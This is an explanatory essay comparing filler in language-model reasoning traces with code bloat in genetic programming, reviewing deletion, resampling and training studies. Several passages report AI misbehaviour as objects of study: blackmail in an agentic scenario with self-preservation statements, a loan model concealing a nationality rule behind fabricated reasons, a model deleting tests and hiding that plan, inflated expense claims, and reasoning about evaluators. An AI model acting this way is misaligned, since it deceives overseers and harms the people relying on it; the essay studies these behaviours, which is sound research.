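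Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it contributes almost nothing to the answer, and count steps that score 0.005 or less. On competition mathematics, nearly 60% of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B met that threshold, as did about 35% from Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% from Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of these steps were intermediate calculations, which don't look decorative, and some were checks. In one example, a correct check came after steps with altered numbers, but the model didn't use the check and gave the wrong answer.

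Low scores for individual steps don't prove that those steps can all be removed together, so Zhao and colleagues tested that too. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's traces preserved most of its accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly damaged it. They also trained a smaller model, Nemotron3-Nano-30B, on 300 traces with half the steps removed. On competition problems, its traces shrank from 732 to 488 tokens and its accuracy stayed at 88%. (The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but it is a reduction of one third.) The training result is stronger evidence than the deletions alone, because the trained model writes the shorter traces itself instead of continuing from edited ones.

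Decorative steps resemble inoperative code more than inviable code. Zhao and colleagues found a direction in the models' internal activations that separates high-scoring steps from low-scoring ones. In cases where a model had ignored a correct check and answered wrongly, adding this direction while the model processed the check corrected up to about 51% of the answers, so the ignored checks contained information the model could use.

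However, the score can miss steps that help only through later ones, because it depends on the answer the model gives immediately after the step, without the rest of the trace. For example, a sentence such as "let me convert this to decimal first" can't improve the answer until the model has done the conversion.

### Letting the model write on

The fairest equivalent of running a program again is to stop the trace at some point and let the model write the rest afresh. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this for every sentence of 20 traces, 100 times per sentence. The traces came from a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 working on ten problems that it solved only some of the time. To judge a sentence S, they compared the answers the model reached after writing S with those it reached after writing a sentence T with a different meaning:

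importance(S) = D_KL[ p(answer | T in place of S) ‖ p(answer | S) ].

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and it is zero when they are the same.

One of the problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20. But the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three, so the answer is 19. The model's reasoning leads toward 20 until the thirteenth sentence, where it starts converting the number to decimal. Continuations that include this sentence are right far more often than those that start just before it. Forcing the model to answer immediately doesn't show this effect at all, because the model hasn't done the conversion yet.

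Across all 20 traces, forcing the model to answer made calculations look like the most important steps. When the model could keep writing, the most important sentences were those where it made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step. Calculations often made little difference, since the model would have done them anyway once it had the plan.

Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, followed the same idea along whole traces. They define the potential of a partial trace as the probability that the model will reach the right answer from there:

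pot(partial trace) = P(correct answer | question, partial trace).

They estimated the potential from 128 continuations at each point, mostly on problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition. The potential would climb steadily if every part of a trace helped, but it did so in only 15% to 45% of the correct traces, depending on the model. It sometimes dropped sharply when the model followed a promising idea that led nowhere. Such drops occurred in 18% of the correct traces from Qwen3-32B and 41% of those from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. These passages were worse than introns because they made a right answer less likely, but outcome-based training would reward them along with the rest of the trace.

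Other traces had a potential close to zero until just before the end. Bachmann and colleagues attribute nearly all of these to guessing. In one, Qwen3-0.6B wrote at length about a problem and then gave the correct answer, 80. It also wrote that its reasoning did not support this answer, so the reasoning probably did nothing.

A flat stretch in the potential doesn't normally show that those steps are unnecessary. Bachmann and colleagues point out that a long multiplication may leave the potential unchanged because the model can do it reliably, even though the model needs it to get the answer. If we cut the trace before the multiplication and let the model continue, it writes the multiplication again. The potential therefore identifies the steps that are hard for the model, but it may not identify easy steps that are also necessary.

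### When the edit changes the model's behaviour

This tendency to write missing material again affects any test that lets the model continue. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested it in a scenario where models can blackmail someone by threatening to expose his affair. They resampled a sentence until its content stayed out of the rest of the trace, and only then measured the effect on the decision. Sentences that planned the blackmail appeared more important than other types, whereas all types had seemed about equally important in a simpler test that allowed the content to come back.

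Removing declarations of self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", took one to four attempts and hardly changed the decision. In these models, the declarations had about as much influence on the blackmail as an intron has on a program's output, even though they look like the motive to a human reader.

Macar and colleagues also inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt. Sentences written by hand or copied from other traces had an average effect close to zero. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. Models often ignored or quickly overrode text that did not fit, whereas inserting a no-operation into a program does not change how the rest of it runs.

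Unfamiliar text can therefore make a step look less important than it is if the model repairs the damage, and it could make filler look useful if the gap itself confuses the model. To guard against this, Nikankin and colleagues also required the model to give the shortened trace a fairly high probability. That rules out the most unnatural edits, but the model may still respond differently to a plausible shortened trace than to its original.

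Testing parts separately can also miss small effects that add up. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and chose 40 traces that followed the hint without mentioning it. They copied the opening sentences of each trace into a prompt without the hint. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model chose the wrong answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. Testing each sentence separately could therefore show almost no effect, even though together the sentences changed the answer.

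### Text that is idle only on the test

Nearly all of these studies use mathematics problems, many of them easy for the models, so some of the apparent filler may be a local intron. Zhai and colleagues' results suggest this. DeepSeek-R1 needed an average of 1.6 steps before it could give the right answer on the easiest level of MATH-500, and 19 on the hardest. For the smallest of their four models, redundancy fell from 73% on the easiest level to 46% on the hardest. Writing at length can be nearly useless on easy problems but necessary on hard ones, so a model that learned from easy problems to stop doing it might do worse on the rest.

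Checking is the clearest example of a step that a deletion test can mistake for filler. In the base-16 trace, the model doubted its first answer of 20, worked the problem out another way and got 19. If the first answer had been right, deleting the check would not have changed the result, and the test would have counted the check as filler.

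## Useless content that is copied along with success

Hitchhiking is one of the earliest explanations for why selection spreads code that does nothing, even though such code can't make a program fitter. Selection copies whole programs, including any useless code in the good ones. Training also rewards whole reasoning traces, so this theory of bloat applies to them more directly than most others do.

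### Passengers in evolved programs

The idea comes from genetic algorithms, an older relative of GP that usually breeds strings of bits. Suppose a string does best when its first two blocks of four bits are both 1111. A string that begins 1111 0000 will have many offspring because of its first block, and most of them will inherit the 0000. Banzhaf and Bakurov (2024) explain in *On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming* that such a hitchhiker can do harm by keeping a good block from taking its place beside the 1111.

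In 1994 Tackett proposed that introns spread through GP populations in the same way. In the toy run with x² + x + 1, the perfect child contained (x − x), so selection would copy (x − x) whenever it copied that child. *Controlling Bloat* (Silva, 2008) reports Tackett's main evidence, which is that programs grew in direct proportion to the selection pressure and stopped growing only when selection ignored fitness. Hitchhiking predicts this, because introns can't spread by being attached to successful code if selection doesn't favor that code. Several other theories of bloat predict it too, so the result mostly counts against the idea that crossover alone makes programs grow.

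The standard objection is that hitchhiking explains how introns spread but not why they accumulate. Once the perfect child's descendants have taken over, every program contains one (x − x), but hitchhiking doesn't explain how any of them would get a second. Crossover can add another copy to a program, but it can just as easily remove one, and when it produces two children, one gains the code that the other loses. Programs will keep growing only if something makes gains outnumber losses.

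Altenberg suggested one such asymmetry: a program near the minimum size has almost no code to lose but can still gain some. This can't be the whole explanation, because it should also make programs grow under random selection, and Tackett found no growth there.

### One useless word in training

In genetic programming, useless code is more likely to be copied along with useful code when the two are close together, because crossover is less likely to separate them. Distance matters much less in a reasoning trace. Every token gets the same advantage, so a useless word 10,000 tokens away from the useful step is reinforced as much as one right next to it. Sampling can still separate them, because the model may not write the word the next time it takes the useful step.

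Suppose a model writes "marinade" in 10% of its traces, whatever else it does, and the word has no effect on the answer. For each question the model writes four traces, two right and two wrong, with advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. The net push on the word is then

push = (right traces containing the word) − (wrong traces containing the word).

On average this is 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, so the expected change is zero. But in about 31% of groups the two numbers differ, and training makes the word slightly more or less likely, with equal probability. If the word's frequency stayed near 10%, this random drift would typically leave a surplus of about 19 pushes in one direction after 1,000 groups.

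A correct trace gets a larger advantage when the question is hard. If only one of eight traces is right, its advantage is +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. A useless word in the correct trace is then reinforced as much as it would be penalized for appearing in all seven failures.

According to 1a3orn, a spandrel might start when the successful traces on some long and difficult problems happen to repeat a word after a piece of good reasoning. Training strengthens both the reasoning and the repetition, so the next time the model reasons like that, it repeats the word. 1a3orn compares this to an athlete who wins a few important games in red socks and then wears them to every important game.

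Now suppose that the word is correlated with success but still has no effect on it. The model solves 17 × 6 either by splitting it into 60 and 42, which gives the right answer 80% of the time, or by guessing, which is right 20% of the time. After a split it writes "marinade" in 20% of cases, and after a guess it never does. Training makes splitting more common, with these results:

| Traces that split the sum | Traces containing the word | Right answers with the word | Right answers without it |
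|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 80% | 47% |
| 75% | 15% | 80% | 62% |
| 100% | 20% | 80% | 80% |

The word's frequency grows steadily from 10% to 20%, and anyone comparing right and wrong traces during that time would find the word more often in the right ones. The covariance equation that Soubki and colleagues use would measure this growth but not whether the word had helped.

Growth stops at 20% because splits without the word succeed just as often as splits with it. Reinforcing the traces without the word makes it less likely after a split, and on average this cancels the gain from reinforcing the traces that contain it. Hitchhiking therefore has the same limit here as in GP. It can make a word more common as the useful step becomes more common, but it doesn't make the word more likely to follow that step.

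The word could rise above 20% if it happened to appear in successful attempts at hard problems, or if it had some effect on the answer. It could also rise indirectly, if an update that strengthens good reasoning also strengthens a style of writing that includes the word.

### Gibberish in Meta's code model

The most direct report of useless text spreading with success is *CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025), which describes training Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter programming model, with a variant of GRPO. Gibberish usually lowered the reward, so it became rarer early in reinforcement learning. Later it could become more common again, when some traces containing gibberish succeeded and training reinforced them. This happened especially in software engineering tasks, where the model works through a repository and edits files.

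In those tasks, useless text can easily be rewarded along with useful work. An attempt can last up to 128 turns and 131,000 tokens, and the model gets one reward at the end, based mainly on whether the finished code passes hidden tests. It can write a stretch of nonsense, recover, and still pass. The early fall in gibberish also makes sense, since gibberish that usually derails the work will appear mostly in failed attempts.

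Another possible explanation for the later rise is that some of the gibberish helped. Meta's team mentions the rise only as its reason for adding a filter, and doesn't try to distinguish between the two explanations.

The filter rejects any trace that contains even one token that is both rare and very improbable at that point. Code World Model has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, numbered so that rarer tokens tend to have higher numbers. A token triggers the filter if

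token number > 100,000 and log p < −log(128,256) − 2,

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token when writing it. The second condition means a probability below about 1 in 950,000, which is less than a seventh of what the token would get if the model picked from its vocabulary at random. The team set the thresholds to avoid false alarms, and reports that the filter stopped any increase in gibberish. It also worked better than detectors that used only a token's probability and position.

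This filter should catch nonsense that the model produces by accident, but it would probably miss habits the model has already learned. Once a model has learned to write "disclaim" ten times in a row, each repetition is highly probable and wouldn't trigger the filter. The same is true of "watchers" in its new sense. The filter may still prevent some of these habits if it rejects the first few successful traces that contain them.

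### Reasons that training left behind

A whole chain of reasoning can also be copied along with success without contributing to it. In *Do models say what they learn?*, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to approve or reject invented loan applications. The model wrote its reasoning before its recommendation. They rewarded it mainly for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American, a rule they never told it.

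The model learned the rule within about 150 training steps and followed it on about 99.5% of 2,000 new applications, but it never gave nationality as a reason. The word "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of its responses, compared with 42.8% before training, usually just in a summary of the application. In one pair of applications that differed only in nationality, both applicants spent $1,090 a year more than they earned. The model wrote that this was a minor concern for the Canadian, but that the American's risk of default was relatively high.

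Biddulph (2025) argues in *Vestigial reasoning in RL* that reasoning like this is vestigial, left over from training as some organs are left over from evolution. Early in training, the model approves some Canadian applicants by luck after writing ordinary remarks about steady jobs and small loans. Training strengthens the remarks along with the approvals. Eventually the model can get the answer straight from the application, but nothing makes it stop writing the remarks.

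Biddulph predicted that the trained model would give similar answers if it couldn't reason first, and Arditi ran the test.

| Condition | Recommendations that followed the rule |
|---|---|
| Reasoning first | 99.5% |
| Immediate recommendation, original instructions | 73.6% |
| Immediate recommendation, instructions that don't ask for reasoning | 81.3% |

Biddulph concludes that the reasoning is vestigial and attributes the drop in accuracy to the unfamiliar format. That seems too strong. There are only two recommendations to choose from, so guessing would score about 50%. When the model answered immediately, it kept about half to two thirds of its advantage over guessing, and its error rate rose from 0.5% to roughly 19% or 26%. The model can clearly do much of the task without its trace, but these figures don't show that the trace does nothing when it is present.

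Another test in Arditi and colleagues' study suggests that the reasoning strongly affects the model's recommendation. They took 1,200 responses in which the reasoning didn't mention nationality, changed the applicant's nationality in the application, and had the model choose its recommendation again with the same reasoning. If the recommendations depended only on nationality, all of them should have flipped, but about 85% stayed the same.

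The two results are compatible if the model has two routes to the answer. It can use nationality directly, with some errors, or it can let nationality influence its reasoning and then follow that reasoning. When the two routes conflict, the model usually follows the reasoning. This resembles the program with two copies of b = a × a, which could lose either copy but not both. Biddulph notes that the trace and the model's internal processing may duplicate each other's work. "Redundant" would be more accurate than "vestigial" for most of these traces.

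Useless reasoning survives partly because training runs out of errors to learn from. Arditi and colleagues sampled eight responses per application. If each response is right 99.5% of the time, all eight are right in about 96% of groups, and in those groups the correctness reward can't favour a shorter or more honest trace over a padded one. Biddulph expects the mix of reasoning styles to stay fixed from that point on.

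Arditi and colleagues also tried rules based on gender, age, education, occupation and net income, which let them check whether correlation with success predicts what spreads. For each rule, they compared how often the untrained model was right when it used the relevant attribute in its reasoning and when it didn't. Training tended to make the model use the attribute more if using it went with right answers, and less if it went with wrong ones. The changes were modest for most attributes, even though by the end of training the model's decisions depended almost entirely on the rule.

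Biddulph's example is a rule that approves only applicants with a negative net income. An untrained model that discusses income will usually treat a positive net income as a good sign and get the answer wrong. Traces that ignore income, or play it down and talk about the applicant's degree, do better, so training reinforces them. This fits the theory, but the remarks about income weren't useless, since they probably caused the wrong answers. The result therefore shows training responding to content that affects the answer, and doesn't measure how much useless content is copied along with success.

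Some useless text in a reasoning trace may have been useful earlier in training. Biddulph discusses an OpenAI experiment in which a model could pass programming tasks by deleting the tests. When OpenAI rewarded only the outcome, the model learned to state this plan briefly and carry it out. When OpenAI also penalised it for mentioning the plan, it wrote a long trace that seemed to be a real attempt at the problem, and hinted at the deletion only at the end. Biddulph guesses that the model originally tried to solve the problem, gave up and then deleted the tests, and that training kept the whole sequence even after the attempt no longer served a purpose. He says this is speculation and suggests checking it against traces from earlier in training.

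A commenter under Biddulph's post reports a case where the reasoning seems to have had no effect on what the model did. The model filed expense claims and earned more reward for larger sums, but lost reward if it openly planned to lie in its reasoning. It learned to inflate its claims after innocent-looking reasoning, and continued to do so when the commenter deleted the reasoning. The penalty applied to the reasoning trace itself, as it did in OpenAI's experiment, so neither case shows what outcome-based training does alone.

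### Would removing the odd words cost anything?

If odd words are useless and were only copied along with successful reasoning, removing them should reduce accuracy little or not at all. The strongest apparent evidence against this came from Jozdien's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), which reports that cutting traces off once they became illegible reduced accuracy by 53%, and concludes that the illegible parts contribute to performance.

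One problem with this conclusion is that cutting off a trace also removes any readable reasoning that would have followed, so accuracy could fall even if the gibberish did nothing. A fairer test would delete only the gibberish and let the model continue.

The other problem is that much of the gibberish in the study may not have come from training. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, Nostalgebrist repeated the tests on DeepSeek's R1 with the same code but a different company hosting the model. GPT-4o scored how illegible the traces were, with three traces for each of 100 difficult science questions.

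| | Original host | New host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

None of the new traces scored above 5, and nostalgebrist found none that were illegible in any meaningful sense. In the original data, 42 of the 60 most illegible traces led to wrong answers. On the questions with the worst average scores, 78% of the original answers were wrong, compared with 48% of those from the new host. The original host had probably set up the model badly, and a setup fault is not evidence of what training reinforced. The fault also removes most of the reason to think that R1's traces were nearly as illegible as R1-Zero's.

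The rerun convinced Jozdien that bad hosting had contaminated the results. He still thinks parts of the paper show models getting some use out of illegible text, and points out that such text could help a model even if readable reasoning would have helped more. The rerun doesn't rule this out, because nostalgebrist compared gibberish with readable reasoning and didn't test the models with no reasoning. In another of Jozdien's experiments, with 100 traces for each of 100 questions, legibility had very little overall correlation with accuracy. We'd expect roughly that result if most of the illegible text did nothing, but also if it helped on some questions and hurt on others, and Jozdien did find individual questions of both kinds.

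DeepSeek's reward for keeping R1 to one language is a cleaner test, though it concerns mixed languages rather than strange words. The reward came with a slight loss of performance, which is roughly consistent with the hitchhiking theory. The loss doesn't prove that the foreign words were useful, because the extra reward may have caused it by competing with the reward for right answers.

Zhao and colleagues' deletion tests don't settle whether o3's "marinade" and "overshadow" are useless, because most of the steps they found useless were normal-looking calculations. The decisive test would be to suppress those words while o3 reasons and see whether its accuracy falls.

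Hitchhiking fits some of o3's vocabulary better than the rest. It can't be the main cause of the repetitive loops, which came almost entirely from safety training. "Watchers" and "scoreboard" spread during capability training, but they refer to something, and the reasoning about graders in which they appear seems to depend on the situation. In one of OpenAI's scenarios, the model learns that a high test score will block its deployment, and its reasoning about being evaluated increased over training. This reasoning did not increase when OpenAI changed the scenario so that a low score would block deployment. A verbal habit that spread only because it accompanied success should appear in both versions.

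That leaves words like "marinade", which were common even on science questions. In a comment under *The unintelligibility is ours*, Biddulph attributes o3's odd words to drift, since nothing encouraged the model to keep writing like a human. This corresponds to the case in the example above where the word is independent of success. A vocabulary contains so many words that a few could become far more common by chance, and those are the ones people notice. Training the same starting model several times with different random samples would help test this explanation. If the odd words arose by chance, each run should end up with different ones, whereas a word that helps, or that reliably accompanies something helpful, should recur across runs.

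### Finer credit

1a3orn attributes spandrels to crude credit assignment, so one remedy may be to score each part of a trace separately. This should work well on passages that make a right answer less likely. Bachmann and colleagues' measurements, for example, could identify such passages, and training could then discourage them even when the trace as a whole succeeds.

Meta's team had this problem with Code World Model, which kept making mistakes when it edited files, even after reinforcement learning. An attempt can contain several failed edits and still pass the tests. The team therefore selected successful attempts by criteria such as having no tool errors, and trained the starting model on them before the next round of reinforcement learning. This reduced the mistakes. The team still judged each attempt as a whole, but by its contents as well as its result.

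Meta also tried to avoid rewarding bad reasoning when the model already knew the answer. Before reinforcement learning, the team removed every mathematics problem that the model had solved without reasoning in all 32 attempts. On such a problem, the model could write a faulty argument, give the answer from memory and be rewarded for both.

A useless word is harder to get rid of. Perfect credit assignment would give "marinade" a score of exactly zero every time, whereas GRPO gives it zero only on average. That would end random drift, including the large pushes from lucky successes on hard problems. But a score of zero isn't a penalty, so a word that was already common would stay common. In the example with 17 × 6, the word would still rise from 10% to 20%, because perfect credit would still make the model split the sum more often, and the word follows one in five splits.

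## Extra content as protection against damage

The protective theory holds that useless code gives a program an advantage, whereas hitchhiking can spread such code without its giving any. Crossover usually does harm when it changes working code, and in a program with plenty of useless code, it is more likely to change that instead. The program's children are therefore more likely than a leaner program's to work as well as their parent. Langdon notes that Tackett credited the idea to Andrew Singleton, and *Node Preservation and its Effect on Crossover in Cartesian Genetic Programming* (2025) still describes it as a prominent theory of bloat.

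The theory depends on crossover cutting a GP program at one random point, however long the program is. Trained reasoning has no crossover, so the theory applies to it only if something else damages it in the same way.

### Effective fitness

Nordin and Banzhaf put the theory into a formula. Suppose programs reproduce in proportion to their fitness f, where higher is better. Crossover then ruins some of the copies, and the share of the population that a program holds changes from P to roughly

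P × (f / f̄) × (1 − p_c × p_d × C_e/C_a),

where f̄ is the population's average fitness. C_e is the program's effective length and C_a its absolute length, so C_e/C_a is the chance that a random cut lands in working code. The probability that a copy undergoes crossover at all is p_c, and p_d is the probability that a cut in working code lowers the fitness. Nordin and Banzhaf combine the last bracket with f and call the result the effective fitness:

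f_e = f (1 − p_c × p_d × C_e/C_a).

With p_c = 0.9 and p_d = 0.8, programs with 50 working instructions compare as follows.

| Program | Fitness f | Absolute length C_a | Effective fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No padding | 10 | 50 | 2.8 |
| 5 useless instructions | 10 | 55 | 3.45 |
| 450 useless instructions | 10 | 500 | 9.28 |
| 4,950 useless instructions | 10 | 5,000 | 9.93 |
| Fitter rival, no padding | 12 | 50 | 3.36 |

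The rival solves the task better, but the program with 450 useless instructions will leave nearly three times as many intact copies. Even five useless instructions are enough to leave more intact copies than the rival. The benefit of adding more soon shrinks, and going from 500 instructions to 5,000 adds only 0.65, but the extra instructions never become a disadvantage because the formula has no penalty for length.

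Having less working code also protects a program. Suppose a program has fitness 10 and 60 instructions, 50 of which work, giving it an effective fitness of 4. If useless instructions replace 20 of the working ones and fitness drops to 9, effective fitness rises to 5.76, so the worse program spreads. Nordin and Banzhaf regard this effect as undesirable in most applications. The effect is consistent with their run, in which the effective length fell before the absolute length began to rise sharply.

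Early in that run, crossover most often caused a severe loss of fitness, and the next most common result was no change. After about generation 15, harmful crossovers became rarer as introns took up more of each program. Introns were protecting the programs by then, but this doesn't establish that introns accumulated because of that protection. Introns that had spread for any other reason would have protected the programs just as well.

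### Does protection cause the growth?

A better test is to add damage and see whether programs grow faster. In *An Analysis of the Causes of Code Growth in Genetic Programming*, Soule and Heckendorn (2002) added mutations that alter a single node, and the programs grew faster. Changing one node doesn't make a program longer, so the extra growth presumably came from selection favouring programs that could absorb the changes. Soule and Heckendorn call this strong evidence for the protective theory.

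Other experiments count against the protection hypothesis, at least as a full explanation. Silva describes an experiment by Tackett that used a less damaging crossover, which produces many children at a time and keeps only the best. If programs grow because padding protects them from damage, they should have grown less with this crossover, but they grew just as much.

Luke (2000), in *Code Growth is Not Caused by Introns*, tested the theory more directly by preventing inviable code (code that can't affect the output whatever replaces it) from propagating. According to Silva, Luke did this by marking the inviable regions so that crossover couldn't cut there, which removed any protection they gave. The trees grew even more, and Luke concludes that inviable code is a symptom of growth.

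Code that is merely inoperative, such as (x − x), could still be the cause of bloat, but it protects a tree poorly because crossover inside it usually changes the output. Silva points out that most of the theory about protection came from work on linear programs and may not fully apply to trees. She also reports that Brameier and Banzhaf later identified neutral crossovers, which leave fitness unchanged, as the main cause of growth even in linear programs.

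Harmless crossovers can lengthen programs through what Soule called removal bias. Suppose a tree contains an inviable branch of seven nodes, meaning that no code placed there can affect the output. A crossover that removes code only from this branch does no harm, and it can remove at most seven nodes. The piece it inserts can have 5 nodes or 500. Children undamaged by crossover therefore tend to have lost small pieces and gained pieces of any size.

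Silva describes how Soule separated this effect from protection with two modified crossovers. One kept a child only if it was fitter than its parents, and growth almost stopped. The other also kept children that were equally fit, and the programs still grew substantially, though less than usual. Both rules discard damaged children, so protection alone can't explain why programs still grew under the second. Luke objects that the stricter rule fills the population with copies of parents, which may only delay growth. But average fitness still improved faster than with ordinary crossover, which suggests that evolution hadn't stalled.

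Soule and Heckendorn also measured the branches that crossover removed and added. Removing a larger branch harmed fitness more, while the size of the added branch mattered much less. Removal bias depends on this asymmetry. They take the measurements as evidence against drift, the theory that programs lengthen simply because a given behaviour has more long versions than short ones.

The asymmetry doesn't require introns. In *Modification Point Depth and Genome Growth in Genetic Programming* (2003), Luke argues that changes far from the root of a tree do less harm. Large trees have more places far from the root, and the branches there are small. Selection therefore favours large parents and the removal of small branches, whether or not the code does anything.

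Introns therefore do protect programs in GP, but this protection is probably not the main reason that trees grow. Banzhaf and Bakurov note that a program that is harder to damage is also harder to improve, and Soule and Heckendorn found that the nodes near the root were effectively fixed within the first few generations.

### When longer programs take more hits

Padding can protect a program only if the amount of damage doesn't grow with the program's length, as when crossover happens once per child. If each node has its own fixed chance of mutating, padding gives no protection, because a longer program gets proportionally more mutations and the working part gets as many as it would without padding.

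*The Struggle for Existence* (Stevenson, 2023) simulates animals that look for food, move and reproduce. Each animal is controlled by a program of up to 27 instructions, and there is no crossover. In one version, every animal dies after its first turn, in which it can carry out only two instructions. The short program XM, which reproduces and then moves, soon took over. After 20,000 generations, longer programs began to replace it, although they ran the same two instructions and never reached the rest.

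Each child had a 1 in 30 chance of a mutation and never received more than one. Any mutation to XM affects working code, but in a program that fills all 27 places only about 2 mutations in 27 do, so roughly 1 child in 400 suffers damage that matters. When Stevenson instead gave every instruction its own chance of mutating, the longer programs lost their advantage. The programs, the world and the task were the same in both runs, so this is much cleaner evidence than a comparison of crossover methods, but it comes from one very odd world. In Stevenson's other worlds, running a useless instruction used up part of the animal's turn, and bloated programs lost to leaner ones.

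Several GP researchers have used the same principle to control size. *Uniform Subtree Mutation* (Van Belle and Ackley, 2002) introduced a form of mutation in which the fraction of a tree affected doesn't shrink as the tree grows. On six standard problems it produced far smaller trees than crossover, with somewhat worse solutions. Mixing it with crossover sometimes gave trees that were both smaller and better. *Exploiting disruption aversion to control code bloat* (Stevens, Heckendorn and Soule, 2005) contained growth without a significant loss of fitness by performing several crossovers on each pair of parents. *ULTRA!* (Spector and Helmuth, 2013) goes further, aiming for "no hiding from mutation". It treats a program as a flat sequence in which every element is about equally likely to mutate, usually with a probability of 1%.

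### What can damage a reasoning trace

A language model is closer to Spector and Helmuth's method than to crossover, because it writes each trace from scratch and may sample a wrong token at any step. One wrong digit can ruin the answer, and adding filler elsewhere doesn't make that error less likely.

Suppose a solution needs k tokens, and each has a probability ε of going wrong in a way that ruins the answer. The chance of getting through is

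(1 − ε)^k.

With ε = 0.001 and k = 200, the chance of success is 82%. The total length of the trace doesn't appear in the formula, so adding 800 tokens of harmless filler would leave the chance at 82%. In practice filler may do harm, because the model reads everything it has written, whereas Stevenson's animals never reach their spare instructions. If each filler token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing the model to make a mistake it doesn't recover from, the 800 tokens reduce the chance of success to 76%.

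Training updates can also do damage, because an update on one question changes how the model handles others. But the update changes the probabilities of individual tokens wherever they occur, so surrounding them with filler doesn't protect them. A length limit cuts traces only at the end, so padding makes the model more likely to reach the limit before it answers. The original form of GRPO spreads the penalty for a wrong answer over all of its tokens, so each token in a longer answer is penalized less, but this protects mistakes more than good reasoning.

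*Stochastic grammar-based GP* is a close parallel to this kind of training. It stores probabilities for the rules that generate programs and samples new programs from them, with no crossover and no stored population of programs. *Avoiding the Bloat with Stochastic Grammar-based Genetic Programming* predicts that such a system should not need introns to protect programs, and Silva lists it among the forms of GP that don't seem to bloat. That fits the argument about traces, but the method differs from ordinary GP in too many ways to show that it avoids bloat because it lacks crossover.

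Nordin and Banzhaf's other form of protection, having less working code, does apply to reasoning traces. If the model can solve the same problem with 100 necessary tokens, each as reliable as before, its chance of success rises from 82% to 90%. Outcome-based training would reward this reduction even without a length penalty. The theory therefore predicts that reasoning traces will become compressed, rather than padded as programs are.

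This might contribute to the clipped shorthand in some traces, but probably not much. The missing words are mostly articles and forms of "to be", which a model rarely gets wrong, so leaving them out hardly reduces the risk of error. Doing a calculation in fewer tokens can also make each token harder to get right. Splitting 17 × 6 into 60 and 42 takes more tokens than writing 102 at once, but it is safer for a weak model.

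### Checks that repair errors

Some extra text protects an answer because the model uses it to find and correct mistakes. Suppose a model gets 90% of its calculations right and then checks each one. The check corrects 80% of the wrong answers and makes 2% of the right ones wrong. Accuracy rises to 96.2%, so outcome-based training will favour traces that include the check.

In about 88% of these traces, the check only confirms a right answer, so a deletion test would count it as filler. Yet deleting every check before the model answers would lower accuracy by 6 points. A check's usefulness depends on its effect over many attempts, including those in which the model makes a mistake. An intron in GP doesn't need to catch errors, because it protects working code just by taking up space.

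A useful check can still turn into filler as the model improves. If the model reaches 99% accuracy without checking, the same check lowers accuracy to 97.8%, and training should start to discourage it. But if the check no longer spoils right answers and almost no errors remain to correct, it barely affects the reward, so training does little to remove it. Some idle checks in finished models may have begun as protection. Researchers could test this by removing the same kind of check at earlier checkpoints, when the model made more mistakes.

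### How to test for protective padding

The most direct experiment would repeat Stevenson's comparison using a language model. Researchers would train three copies of the same model on the same problems and reward only the final answer. While training the first copy, they would delete one random sentence from each finished trace before the model answers. For the second, they would delete each sentence with a fixed probability. They would leave the third copy's traces intact.

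Suppose a trace has 20 necessary sentences, and losing any one of them spoils the answer half the time. The table shows the expected accuracy if the second copy loses 5% of its sentences.

| Damage to the trace | 20 necessary sentences | The same 20 plus 180 idle ones |
|---|---|---|
| One deletion per trace | 50% | 95% |
| 5% chance of deletion per sentence | 60% | 60% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

Only the first copy would benefit from filler. If filler grows in its traces but not in the other two copies' traces, protection can cause bloat in reasoning. If filler grows equally in all three, something else is causing it.

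The first two copies might also learn to state important results twice, which would help against both kinds of deletion. The researchers would therefore have to separate repetition from idle text. They could switch off the damage and remove each type of sentence in turn, then switch the damage back on and check that the repeated results still help.

This experiment would show whether protective padding is possible, but not whether it happens in normal training, where nobody deletes sentences. To test the latter, researchers could vary the sampling temperature during training, which controls how often the model draws unlikely tokens. A higher temperature causes more slips per token. If traces grow because padding protects them, as GP programs do, a higher temperature should produce more idle filler. If the argument about errors per token is right, a higher temperature should produce more checking,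 and any additional filler would need another explanation.

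## Why programs and traces grow longer

Introns cause bloat in both the hitchhiking and protection explanations. But in *Code Growth, Explicitly Defined Introns, and Alternative Selection Schemes* (1998), Smith and Harries found that removing intron behaviour slowed program growth without stopping it. Some of the growth must therefore have another cause, and a cause that doesn't depend on introns might also make reasoning traces longer.

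### More long programs than short ones

*Fitness causes bloat* (Langdon and Poli, 1998) proposed that programs grow because there are many more long ways to write a solution than short ones. Suppose a machine stores one bit, which starts at 0, and has two instructions, "flip the bit" and "do nothing". The task is to finish with a 1. A program succeeds if it contains an odd number of flips, which is true of exactly half the programs of any given length, so a long program is no more likely to succeed than a short one. But there is only 1 successful program of length 1, compared with 512 of length 10 and 524,288 of length 20, so nearly all the successful programs are long.

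Once a search has found a good program, most changes make it worse and very few improve it, so the children that survive are mostly as fit as their parents. If the search is not biased toward any length, it will find long programs of that fitness more often than short ones, because more long ones exist.

Langdon and Poli tested this on a standard problem in which a simulated ant follows a trail of food. They compared runs with and without selection and concluded that selection for fitness caused the growth. Their runs used mutation, so the result doesn't depend on crossover. However, Soule and Heckendorn's measurements of branch sizes count against the theory in runs that use crossover.

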